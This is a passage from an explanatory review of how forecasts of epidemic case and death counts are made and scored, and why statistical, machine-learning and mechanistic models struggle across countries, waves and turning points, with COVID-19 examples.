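# Do forecasts of epidemic counts hold up across countries and epidemic phases?

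## How epidemic counts are forecast and scored

Epidemic forecasting predicts how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths an infectious disease will cause over the next days or weeks. Health authorities use these forecasts to plan staff, beds and supplies. The forecasts are based on count series, which are the numbers of cases, admissions or deaths that one place reports per day or week. A statistical or machine-learning model finds patterns in past counts from one or more series and extends them forward. Those patterns may not hold in another country or in the next wave of the same outbreak.

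Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, distinguish forecasts from scenario projections. A forecast is an unconditional estimate of future data, so anyone can check it once the data arrive. A scenario projection describes what would happen under certain assumptions, such as faster vaccination, so it may turn out wrong only because those assumptions were not met.

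### From an infection to a reported count

COVID-19 infections take days to appear in official counts. Some days pass before symptoms start and more before the person gets a test, and then the laboratory needs time to return the result and the health authority needs time to record it. In *Relaxing restrictions at the pace of vaccination increases freedom*, a modelling study that used German data, laboratories returned half of their results the day after the test, 30% on the second day and 10% on the third, and reporting took about one day more. Delays can be much longer when nobody is looking for the disease. *Autochthonous dengue outbreak in Marche Region, Central Italy, August to October 2024* gives an average reporting delay of 23.4 days before doctors detected the outbreak and 10 days afterwards.

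Authorities usually file a case under the date of the test or the report because they rarely know the date of infection, so one day's count mixes infections from many earlier days. *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that this practice also adds noise unrelated to the disease. The most recent counts tend to be too low because some reports have yet to arrive. Forecasters can correct for this with a nowcast, an estimate of the current count that allows for the missing reports.

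Case counts miss many infections, and the share they capture, called ascertainment, changes over time. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* estimated that the median US state diagnosed about 13% of infections in spring 2020, while the national figure was between 24% and 35% in the last four months of that year. These estimates are rough and depend on the assumed fatality rate. A week with 10,000 infections would produce 1,300 reported cases at 13% ascertainment and 3,000 at 30%, so reported cases can rise even when infections do not.

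Reporting gaps between countries are far larger. *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022* compared antibody surveys with cumulative case reports. By the third quarter of 2021, the median was 1.8 infections per reported case in high-income countries of the Americas and about 177 in the African region. A model fitted to case counts therefore reflects local testing as well as the spread of the disease, and it can't separate the two from the counts alone.

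Death counts lag case counts but are steadier. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, note that death reports contain fewer errors and later corrections than case reports, and that the delay between infection and death varies widely, which smooths out sudden jumps. A result about death forecasts therefore may not hold for case forecasts.

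### Phases, turning points and horizons

Whether an epidemic is growing depends on the effective reproduction number, $R_t$, the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. Above 1, infections rise; below 1, they fall. One common estimator, which Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, recommend for near-real-time use, divides today's new infections by the number of people infected earlier, weighted by how infectious they should be by now:

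$$R_t = \frac{I_t}{\sum_{s} I_{t-s}\, w_s}$$

Here $I_t$ is the number of new infections on day $t$, and $w_s$ is the probability that $s$ days separate one person's infection from an infection that person causes.

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, used estimates of $R_t$ to classify each week in each US state by epidemic phase. A week was increasing if $R_t$ had a 90% probability of being above 1, and decreasing if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks that met neither threshold were peaks if they fell between an increase and a decrease, and nadirs, or low points, if they fell between a decrease and an increase. A turning point is when an epidemic passes from one phase to another. This classification needs hindsight, because forecasters can only guess that a week is a peak until the decline has begun.

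The horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks, and the exact number of days depends on when the forecast is submitted. In the US project that Cramer, Huang and colleagues describe, a "1 week ahead" death forecast submitted between Tuesday 6 and Monday 12 October 2020 referred to the week that ended on Saturday 17 October, eleven days after the earliest submission date and five days after the latest. The typical gap between one COVID-19 case and the next in a chain of transmission is less than a week, so Sherratt and colleagues argue that a case forecast for more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and detection both stay stable throughout.

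### How the models make a forecast

Most of the models below can produce a range as well as a single number, usually as a median with prediction intervals around it. A 95% interval, for instance, should contain the eventual count 95 times in 100.

The simplest baseline is persistence, which repeats the latest observed count at every horizon. In the US version, the median is the last reported week's count, and the width of the range is based on the size of past week-to-week changes. This baseline never predicts a rise or fall, but it is hard to beat when counts barely change. A model that cannot beat it adds little to what users already know from last week's count.

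ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts a series from its own past values, changes and errors. A small version works on the change from one week to the next, $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$:

$$\Delta y_t = \varphi\, \Delta y_{t-1} + \theta\, \varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of each change that the model failed to predict, and the modeller estimates $\varphi$ and $\theta$ from past data. If $\varphi$ is 0.6 and cases rose by 200 last week, then (leaving the error term aside) the forecast is a rise of 120 next week and 72 the week after. The model carries on the recent trend and lets it fade at a rate learned from the past.

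Tree-based models are trained on a table in which each row pairs recent counts, and perhaps the season or the number of tests, with the count that followed. A decision tree splits the rows by yes-or-no questions ("did cases rise by more than 10% last week?") and predicts the average outcome in each resulting group. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the rows. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast a count higher than any in that data unless the modeller has it predict growth rates instead.

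Neural networks fit a flexible function with many adjustable weights. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward, with fitted "gates" that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. A transformer processes a stretch of the series at once and computes how much each past week should influence the prediction. Both usually need many examples, but two years of weekly counts from one country provide only about a hundred data points. This is one reason researchers train on many countries together.

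Mechanistic models start from the way infection spreads. The basic one, which Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, set out, splits a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The rate $\beta$ governs how quickly contacts lead to new infections, and $\gamma$ governs how quickly people recover. A common extension adds an "exposed" group for people who are infected but not yet infectious. The modeller chooses the values that best match recent data, adds a rule for converting infections into reported counts, and runs the equations forward. The infectious group grows as long as $\beta S / (\gamma N)$ exceeds 1, so the model can produce a peak as susceptible people run out, even if the data don't yet contain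 one. The model's main weakness is that $\beta$ shifts when people change their behaviour. Of the 26 case-forecasting models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three included any such change over the forecast period.

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, usually quantile by quantile. It averages the submitted medians, then does the same for each interval edge. The average can be a mean or a median, and the two can differ widely. If three models predict 1,000, 1,200 and 5,000, the mean is 2,400 and the median is 1,200. The European project that Sherratt and colleagues describe began with means and switched to medians in July 2021, after a few highly anomalous submissions had produced extremely wide ranges.

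A pretrained time-series model is a large model trained on many unrelated series and then applied to a new one with little or no further fitting.

### Three questions about generalisation

Saying that a model "generalises" can mean any of three things: that a model fitted to Italy's first wave still works in Italy's second; that a single model fitted to Italy, Spain and France together (pooled training) works in France; or that a model fitted only to Italy and Spain works in Poland.

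A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. The pooled model's training data reflect France's level of ascertainment and weekly reporting pattern, but not Poland's. A test on an unseen country can also be easier than it looks. Waves often reach neighbouring countries at about the same time, so if the Italian training data cover the same months as the Polish test data, they in effect already include the wave. A forecaster working in real time would not have those data. The strict version of the test withholds both the country and the period from training.

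It also matters whether the modeller freezes the model or refits it as new data come in. Many forecasters refit every week, so they keep the same procedure from one wave to the next, but its fitted parameters may change completely.

### Scores

The simplest score for single-number forecasts is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the forecast $\hat{y}_i$ and the observed count $y_i$ over $N$ forecasts. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each distance by the observed count first:

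$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{y_i}$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) is measured in cases or deaths, so large countries and high peaks dominate it. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) puts small and large places on one scale, but it is undefined when the observed count is zero, and it treats a miss of five cases out of ten the same as a miss of 50,000 out of 100,000. It also favours low forecasts, because the error is capped at 100% for forecasts that are too low but has no cap for those that are too high. Some papers report the root mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging and so gives extra weight to the biggest misses.

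Coverage checks the ranges. For intervals running from $l_i$ to $u_i$, it is the share of observed counts that fall inside:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(l_i \le y_i \le u_i)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. If 95% intervals contain only 60% of the outcomes, the forecaster was overconfident. Coverage alone cannot rank models, because a very wide interval, such as zero to a billion, always contains the outcome.

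The weighted interval score (WIS) takes account of both width and misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, adapted it to epidemic forecasts. It starts from a score for a single interval, where $\alpha$ is the probability left outside (0.5 for a 50% interval, 0.05 for a 95% one):

$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

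The forecaster pays for the width of the interval, plus a penalty that grows with the distance if the count lands outside. The WIS then combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + 1/2}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower WIS is better, and the score is in the same units as the count. For a forecast without a range, the WIS equals the absolute error. It is also a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting from wastewater data, calls the WIS the "de facto standard" of the field. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the eleven intervals that Bracher and colleagues described in 2020.

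Suppose two models both forecast a median of 1,000 cases, each with a single 50% interval, one from 900 to 1,100 and the other from 700 to 1,300. If cases jump to 1,400, the narrow interval is 200 wide and misses by 300, so its interval score is $200 + 4 \times 300 = 1{,}400$ and the weighted interval score (WIS) is $(0.5 \times 400 + 0.25 \times 1{,}400)/1.5 \approx 367$. The wide interval is 600 wide and misses by 100, which gives an interval score of 1,000 and a WIS of 300. If cases stay at 1,000 instead, only width adds to the score, so the forecast with the narrow interval has the lower WIS.

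| 50% interval | WIS if the outcome is 1,400 | WIS if the outcome is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | 367 | 33 |
| 700 to 1,300 | 300 | 100 |

Forecasts with wide intervals score better than those with narrow intervals only when the trend breaks. In this example, the narrow model's lead when the trend holds and the wide model's lead when it breaks are both about 67 points, so the wide model scores better overall only if jumps like this happen more than half the time. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the mix of calm and turbulent weeks in the test period. In real forecasts, Lopez and colleagues found that the flat baseline beat most teams during rises and falls only because its intervals were wider.

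Like MAE, the WIS grows with the counts. On raw counts, it also penalizes underestimating growth less than overestimating it by the same factor, as Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. If cases double from 1,000 to 2,000, forecasts of 1,000 and 4,000 are both off by a factor of two, but the first misses by 1,000 and the second by 2,000. They propose taking logarithms before scoring, which makes the two errors equal and puts more weight on missed upswings. Doing this for European COVID-19 forecasts changed the ranking of models.

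Relative WIS deals with another problem, which is that teams skip weeks and places. A team that forecast only quiet weeks would look brilliant on its average score. So the evaluators compare models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both made. For models $i$ and $j$, with $M$ models in all and $B$ for the baseline:

$$\theta_{ij} = \frac{\text{mean WIS of } i}{\text{mean WIS of } j}, \qquad \theta_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M} \theta_{ij}\Big)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_B}$$

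In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) report a relative WIS of 0.61 for the US ensemble of death forecasts, which they interpret as 39% less error than the baseline. A relative WIS depends on the choice of baseline. *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA as its baseline, so its relative scores cannot be compared with scores measured against persistence.

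Forecasts matter most at turning points, but Cramer, Ray and colleagues warn against scoring models only there. Doing so can favour a model that predicts dramatic change all the time and happens to be right when change comes.

### Forecast hubs

A forecast hub is a project that collects forecasts from many teams in one format before the outcome is known, then scores and combines them. A University of Massachusetts laboratory and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it had gathered over 92 million predictions from 110 models. Teams submitted up to 23 quantiles for each death forecast and seven for each case forecast. Software checked the format, the archive time-stamped each file, and the organisers built a weekly ensemble. The European hub started in March 2021 and used the same approach for 32 countries.

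Time-stamped forecasts in a public archive are strong evidence because they are fixed before the outcome is known and stay there even if they turn out badly. Researchers who test a model on a past wave already know how the wave went. Even in good faith, they may choose the training window or settings that suit that wave, and they often use corrected data that wasn't available at the time. Failed attempts may never be published. Archives do allow some late changes. In the death-forecast evaluation, teams submitted or replaced 230 of the 3,555 US files more than a day after the deadline, each time attesting that they were fixing a coding error and had used no newer data.

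Hubs are much less useful for explaining why a model did well, because teams joined and left, changed their methods and described them only briefly. Cramer, Ray and colleagues concede that the other differences between models would confound any attempt to attribute accuracy to one ingredient, such as mobility data. Isolating one factor's effect requires an experiment on past data, in which a researcher can add or remove a single ingredient, or a single country, and keep everything else the same.

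## Why a fitted model can fail when an epidemic changes

A forecast made from past counts works only if the relation between past and future counts stays the same until the forecast date. Two equations show what that relation depends on. The first describes transmission. It is the estimator of $R_t$ given earlier, rearranged:

$$I_t = R_t \sum_{s} w_s\, I_{t-s}$$

New infections equal the effective reproduction number times a weighted sum of past infections. The second equation turns infections into counts. In the form that Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, use, the expected count on day $t$ is

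$$\mathbb{E}[y_t] = \omega_t\, \rho_t \sum_{k} \pi_k\, I_{t-k}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is ascertainment, $\omega_t$ is a weekday effect, and $\pi_k$ is the probability that a reported infection enters the count $k$ days after it happened. For COVID-19, the typical delay is estimated at about ten days, half of it before symptoms and half after. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) explains that the CDC's published estimates of $R_t$ for seasonal influenza also combine a transmission equation with a reporting delay.

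To see what this means for a model that works from counts alone, leave out the delay and the weekday effect. Infections are then simply counts divided by ascertainment, and the two equations combine into one:

$$y_t = \sum_{s} \left( R_t\, w_s\, \frac{\rho_t}{\rho_{t-s}} \right) y_{t-s}$$

This looks like any model that predicts a series from its own past values. But such a model estimates the bracket as a set of fixed numbers, and everything inside the bracket can change during an epidemic.

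When people cut their contacts, $R_t$ falls and every coefficient shrinks in proportion. Immunity has the same effect, usually more slowly. A new variant can raise $R_t$ and can also change the weights $w_s$, because a shorter gap between infections makes recent days matter more. Changes in testing act through the ratio $\rho_t/\rho_{t-s}$. If ascertainment is constant, this ratio is 1, whether the health authority finds 13% of infections or all of them. If ascertainment changes, the coefficients change even though the virus is spreading exactly as before. Goldwasser and colleagues note that telling changes in testing from changes in transmission requires outside data, such as antibody surveys.

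Behaviour is an especially difficult case because it responds to the counts themselves. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), a forecasting model that includes behaviour, starts from a feedback loop in which rising cases frighten people, who then meet less, so later cases fall. Relations learned before an intervention then stop holding when officials most need a forecast.

### A turning point in numbers

Suppose weekly cases have grown by a factor of 1.5 each week to reach 1,000, and from now on each week's count is 0.8 times the previous week's. The table compares three forecasts: one that continues the growth, one from the small ARIMA model described earlier (with $\varphi = 0.6$ and no error term), and persistence.

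| Weeks ahead | Outcome | Growth continues | ARIMA | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 640 | 2,250 | 1,320 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 512 | 3,375 | 1,392 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 410 | 5,063 | 1,435 | 1,000 |

After four weeks, the growth forecast is more than twelve times the outcome, because the ratio of forecast to outcome is multiplied by 1.5/0.8, or nearly 1.9, every week. The persistence forecast is also too high, but only by a factor of 2.4.

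If the growth had continued, persistence would have been 4,063 cases too low, so it isn't the better method in general. If continued growth and a turn are the only two possible outcomes, persistence has the smaller expected absolute error at four weeks only when a turn is more likely than not. In a series where turns are rarer than that, a model fitted to minimise average error will learn to follow the trend and will miss the turns.

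Forecasters also learn late that an epidemic has changed. If infections are counted ten days after they occur, counts keep rising for a while after infections have started to fall. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* retrospectively fitted a growth curve that allowed for several phases to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The curve could identify the three turning points five to ten days after each had passed.

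### Stationarity and what ARIMA can repair

A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. In the weaker sense that matters for ARIMA, its mean and variance are constant, and the correlation between two values depends only on how far apart they are in time. Epidemic counts are far from stationary, because the mean rises during a wave and the fluctuations grow with the counts.

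ARIMA modellers have two standard ways to correct for growth in the counts. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so a 10% swing has the same size at 100 cases as at 10,000. Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one, which removes a steady trend. If counts grow by a factor of 1.5 each week, taking logarithms and then differencing gives a constant 0.405, the natural logarithm of 1.5.

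The flat line lasts only as long as the growth does. In the example above it drops to −0.223 at the turn. If each infection leads to the next exactly one week later, the combined equation shows why:

$$\log y_t - \log y_{t-1} = \log R_t + \log \frac{\rho_t}{\rho_{t-1}}$$

The two transformations remove the easy part of the problem, but a model must still predict the reproduction number and any change in ascertainment, which is much harder.

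A model's coefficients can also become wrong when an epidemic changes. A modeller might estimate $\varphi = 0.6$ from a wave in which rises tended to persist, but in the next wave people may react within days, and the right value may be close to zero. Differencing the series again won't help, because the model would still apply one fixed number to a relation that has changed. Weekly refitting lets the coefficients change, but only after data from the new phase have come in.

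Renewal models, which build on the transmission equation, have the same difficulty, but it is easier to see. In the simple version that *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) presents, $R_t$ follows a random walk, meaning that each value is the last one plus a random step. The central forecast therefore keeps transmission at its latest level, which is persistence applied to the reproduction number rather than the count, and the uncertainty widens with time. At the turning point in the table, the model's central forecast would be close to the growth column, but its range would include other outcomes.

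*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed eight statistical features for 40 epidemic datasets from 27 places. COVID-19, measles and tuberculosis scored high on both non-stationarity and nonlinearity. Influenza's scores were more moderate, and the mosquito-borne diseases stood out for sudden spikes. These differences between diseases are suggestive at best, because more than half of the datasets are about COVID-19 and only one is about measles.

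### Shifts in inputs, in the relation and in measurement

Distribution shift can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which one has happened. Write $x$ for what goes into the model, such as recent counts, and $y$ for the count to be forecast. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which deals with predicting patients' outcomes, gives definitions that carry over directly. In a covariate shift, the inputs differ between training and use. In a concept shift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes:

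$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

A model fitted in Portugal receives larger counts when it is used in Germany. If the two epidemics otherwise behave alike, rescaling those inputs may be enough. A lockdown changes how past counts relate to future ones. For example, counts of 444, 667 and 1,000 in successive weeks would be followed by 1,500 before the lockdown but by 800 after it, and rescaling the inputs cannot correct for that.

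Changes in measurement can also alter the relationship between infections and reported counts. China issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. In *Interpreting, analysing and modelling COVID-19 mortality data*, Sornette, Mearns and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that each of the first four changes multiplied the share of infections detected by between 2.8 and 7.1. Death counts can also be revised, as when Wuhan raised its death toll by 50% on 17 April 2020.

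In count data alone, a change in measurement looks like a change in the relation the model was fitted to, but their effects last for different lengths of time. A single jump in ascertainment distorts estimated growth only while the model is comparing counts from before the jump with counts from after it, whereas a lasting change in $R_t$ causes errors until someone refits the model.

Real shifts tend to mix these types. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) splits a series of influenza-like illness into pre-COVID and COVID periods and treats the break as a concept shift. Forecasting became much harder in the COVID period, especially for convolutional and attention-based neural networks. But part of the break was probably a change in measurement, because influenza-like illness is recorded from symptoms that COVID-19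 also causes, and the pandemic changed who went to a doctor.

### How each kind of model fails

The clearest case is the logistic curve, which many researchers fitted to cumulative case counts in early 2020:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C\left(1 - \frac{C}{K}\right)$$

$C$ is the cumulative count, $r$ the early growth rate and $K$ the final total. New cases peak when $C$ reaches half of $K$, then fall towards zero as $C$ approaches $K$. Nothing in the equation can make them rise again, so a single curve can't produce a second wave, whatever the values of $r$ and $K$.

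Wu, Darcet and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak*, tested how far such curves travel. They fitted the logistic curve and a more flexible relative, the generalised Richards model, to confirmed cases in 29 Chinese provinces outside Hubei between January and March 2020. The Richards model adds two exponents:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C^{p}\left(1 - \left(\frac{C}{K}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

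A value of $p$ below 1 makes early growth slower than exponential, and a small $\alpha$ stretches out the decline after the peak.

Epidemics in the Chinese provinces looked alike. The daily growth rate of cumulative cases shrank exponentially, and in eight of the ten worst-hit provinces the decay rate was between 0.142 and 0.173 per day. In Western Europe, $\alpha$ was small in every country, so cases fell much more slowly after the peak than in most Chinese provinces. Wu and colleagues suggest that European governments locked down after the virus was already spreading locally. Their design can't confirm this, since testing and much else also differed. Still, a curve with the Chinese shape would have forecast too fast a decline in Europe.

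The accuracy of the forecasts depended on timing as much as on place. When the researchers refitted the Chinese data with earlier cut-off dates, the fits made before the peak allowed a huge range of outcomes and tended to predict far more cases than occurred. Seven-day forecasts made on 17 July 2020 were accurate for countries late in their first wave but too low for India, Argentina and Israel. For India, two of the scenarios implied final totals of roughly 1,200 and 4,100 confirmed cases per million people. The researchers could fit the European first waves only by stopping the data at 5 June, because their curves cannot describe a second wave "by construction". They ended their public forecasts in July as second waves took hold.

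In Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths*, Flaxman explained that a US model from the same spring based its predicted decline on the effects of distancing in other countries, especially China: "We are assuming it will happen here in much the same way." Edward Kaplan, an epidemic modeller at Yale, replied, "That is exactly what scares me." At that point deaths had not begun to fall in any US state.

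Tree-based models fail outside the range of their training data. If the first wave peaked at 1,000 weekly cases, a standard random forest trained on that wave will forecast at most 1,000, even after the second wave has passed 3,000. Gradient boosting can forecast somewhat above the highest value it was trained on, but its forecast also stops changing once the inputs pass the last split in the trees.

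Neural networks have no such limit in principle, but a hundred weekly counts give them fewer than a hundred independent examples of how epidemics behave. One wave contains only one peak, and a flexible network can fit that peak in many ways, such as by linking the downturn to cases reaching 40,000, to eight weeks having passed, or to the month being April. These explanations fit the training data equally well but give different forecasts for the next wave.

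*EPI-SST* (2026) tested neural forecasters on only one influenza season, 2019–20, which differed sharply from the training seasons and ended in the disruption of early COVID-19. The existing networks gave ranges that were too narrow. A new network with the transmission equation built in cut calibration error, the gap between stated and actual coverage, by 79% compared with the best rival. It cut the error of the central forecast by only 3%, and that small advantage disappeared over three training runs.

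Mechanistic models can produce a peak, but often for the wrong reason. With $\beta$ fixed at its early value and a basic reproduction number of 2.5 (the value of $R_t$ when nobody is immune), infections keep growing until 60% of the population is no longer susceptible. In the spring of 2020, many countries passed their peak with only a small share of people infected, because contacts had fallen. A model that left out the fall in contacts would have predicted a peak far too late and far too high.

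### Growth rates instead of counts

Many of these failures come from the scale of the counts, which modellers can remove by forecasting the growth rate, $g_t = \log(y_t / y_{t-1})$. Cases rising from 100 to 150 to 225 in one country then give the same data as cases rising from 10,000 to 15,000 to 22,500 in another. Population size cancels, and so does the share of infections reported, if it is constant. The random forest's ceiling becomes the fastest growth in the training data, which a later wave is less likely to exceed than to exceed the highest count.

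This makes it much more sensible to train on several countries, but some national differences remain after the division, including reporting delays. A model trained on a country where cases appear after five days will predict the effect of a lockdown too early in a country where they take fifteen. Weekday patterns also remain in daily data. If Sunday's count is half of Saturday's, the growth rate falls to −0.69 and jumps back on Monday, even though the epidemic hasn't changed. Comparing each day with the same day a week earlier removes most of this effect, except around public holidays.

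Policy changes are harder to account for. Two countries can have the same growth rates for six weeks and then diverge because one government closes schools and the other doesn't. The growth rates don't reflect that decision until its effects appear in the counts. Converting counts to growth rates also removes the total number of people infected so far, which matters once immunity starts to slow the spread.

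Growth rates are also a problem when counts are small. A rise from two cases to four has the same growth rate as a rise from 2,000 to 4,000, and growth from zero is undefined. In the Chinese COVID-19 dataset that Panja and colleagues include, 75% of the daily provincial counts are zero. Finally, the forecaster has to convert growth back into counts, which compounds any errors. Overestimating the weekly growth factor by 10% makes the count 46% too high after four weeks.

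### Can a turning point be forecast?

All of this leaves open whether a better model could see the turn coming. In October 2020 Castro, Ares and colleagues, in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, argued that no model can do so with certainty. They added confinement to the basic susceptible–infectious–recovered model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate $q$ and leave it at a rate $p$, either because their work requires it or because they stop complying. While infections are still few compared with the population, the reproduction number drifts from its starting value $R_0$ towards

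$$R_\infty = R_0\, \frac{p}{p+q}$$

If this limit is below 1, the epidemic peaks and declines. If it is above 1, growth slows for a while, then becomes exponential again until susceptible people run out. Because growth slows in both cases, a slowdown alone doesn't show that a peak is coming.

The researchers fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. They used a Bayesian method, which gives a set of plausible parameter values instead of a single best fit. The model matched the past well, but only 26% of the plausible values led to a peak. The 95% range for future cases ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Spain's active cases peaked around 18 April. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, the forecast date for active cases to drop below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

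To rule out bad data as an explanation, they next generated a noise-free epidemic from the model itself, using parameters under which confinement fails, and fitted the model to the growing phase. The range of possible futures was still very wide, and the epidemic came under control in 3% of them.

The simulation used daily rates of 0.425 for transmission, 0.021 for recovery or death, 0.062 for entering confinement and 0.007 for leaving it, which gives a long-run reproduction number of about 2.05. Lowering the last rate to 0.003 reduces that number to 0.93. After 18 days of confinement, the two epidemics' active cases differ by only 6%, and both are still growing by 13% to 14% a day. Ordinary reporting noise would easily hide this difference. Later, the first epidemic grows by 2% a day while the second slowly shrinks. The Santa Fe Institute gives a similar example, in which slightly weaker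 mitigation doubles the length of an outbreak and typically makes it 3,000 times larger.

Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks from 30 March, the day after the data ended and before the peak. The 26% does not account for this tightening, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes that figure. The fitted rates also imply an $R_0$ of about 20, while Sornette and colleagues list estimates for COVID-19 between 1.4 and 6.5. Castro and colleagues accept that such rates are "effective" values that make the model fit, not measurements of the virus, which is one more reason not to apply them to another country.

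Forecasters can use information besides case counts. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, also found turning points hard to forecast with simple models. But Zika depends on mosquitoes, whose numbers are low from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. When the researchers fixed it at an assumed date close to the real one, their estimate of the outbreak's final size came close to the value from the full data. In March 2020, forecasters had no equally reliable seasonal pattern for estimating when COVID-19 would turn.

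Castro and colleagues criticize forecasts that give a single confident curve, but they support forecasts that give probabilities for different outcomes. Their analysis is also compatible with useful forecasts a week or two ahead, since the two diverging epidemics above are nearly identical at first.

### How predictable outbreaks are

Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, came at the question without choosing a forecasting model. They used permutation entropy, which measures how varied the ups and downs of a series are. The method takes short runs of $d$ consecutive values and keeps only their rank order. With $d = 3$, the runs 100, 150, 225 and 7, 8, 90 both count as "low, middle, high", one of six possible patterns. If pattern $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of the runs, the entropy $H$ and the predictability $\chi$ are

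$$H = -\frac{1}{\log d!} \sum_{j} p_j \log p_j, \qquad \chi = 1 - H$$

Predictability is 1 for a series that always rises, because it has only one pattern, and 0 for pure noise, because all the patterns are equally common.

Scarpino and Petri applied this to more than 25 years of weekly US state data on nine diseases, including influenza, measles, dengue and whooping cough. Most diseases were fairly predictable over windows about as long as one outbreak, but predictability fell for all nine as the windows grew longer. This is unusual, because in most systems with fixed rules a longer record leaves predictability unchanged or improves it. They conclude that the process behind the data changes over time, so a long series is in effect the output of several different models.

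Measles vaccination in the United States provided a natural test, because the mix of patterns in case counts changed and predictability fell after the vaccine arrived. The study argues that the drop in cases can't explain this, since its measure ignores the size of the counts. That holds if every count shrinks by the same factor. But when a state goes from hundreds of weekly cases to a handful, chance determines much of the rank order, which alone would make the series look more random.

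One of the paper's own simulations also weakens the broader conclusion. It modeled an epidemic that restarts after each outbreak on artificial contact networks. Predictability again fell as the time series got longer, even though the simulation's rules never changed. Joining rises, falls and quiet spells into one series may be enough to lower predictability.

High predictability within an outbreak is compatible with the findings of Castro and colleagues. It means that the direction of the counts is regular, which helps with short-term forecasts but gives little information about the height or date of the peak. For example, ten weeks of steady growth score a perfect 1 for predictability but give no information about when the growth will stop.

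The later paper *EpiFlow* uses permutation entropy to decide how many weeks of recent wastewater and hospital data to fit, and reports that predictability drops markedly beyond 10 to 16 weeks. Forecasters often pick the model with the lowest average error over a long stretch of past data. Scarpino and Petri warn that this model may be the wrong one for the current outbreak if the process keeps changing.

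## Retrospective comparisons of statistical models, machine learning and neural networks

Researchers usually compare forecasting models on a past outbreak. They hide the end of the count series, fit each model to the rest and compare its forecasts with the hidden counts. In principle every model then gets the same data, which a forecast hub can't guarantee. The design also works when nobody kept the forecasts made at the time, as is often the case. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reviewed 386 COVID-19 models and could evaluate only seven. Teams qualified only if they forecast deaths at least four weeks ahead in at least five countries and had published dated copies of their earlier forecasts.

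These comparisons disagree about which kind of model is best.

### Studies with different winners

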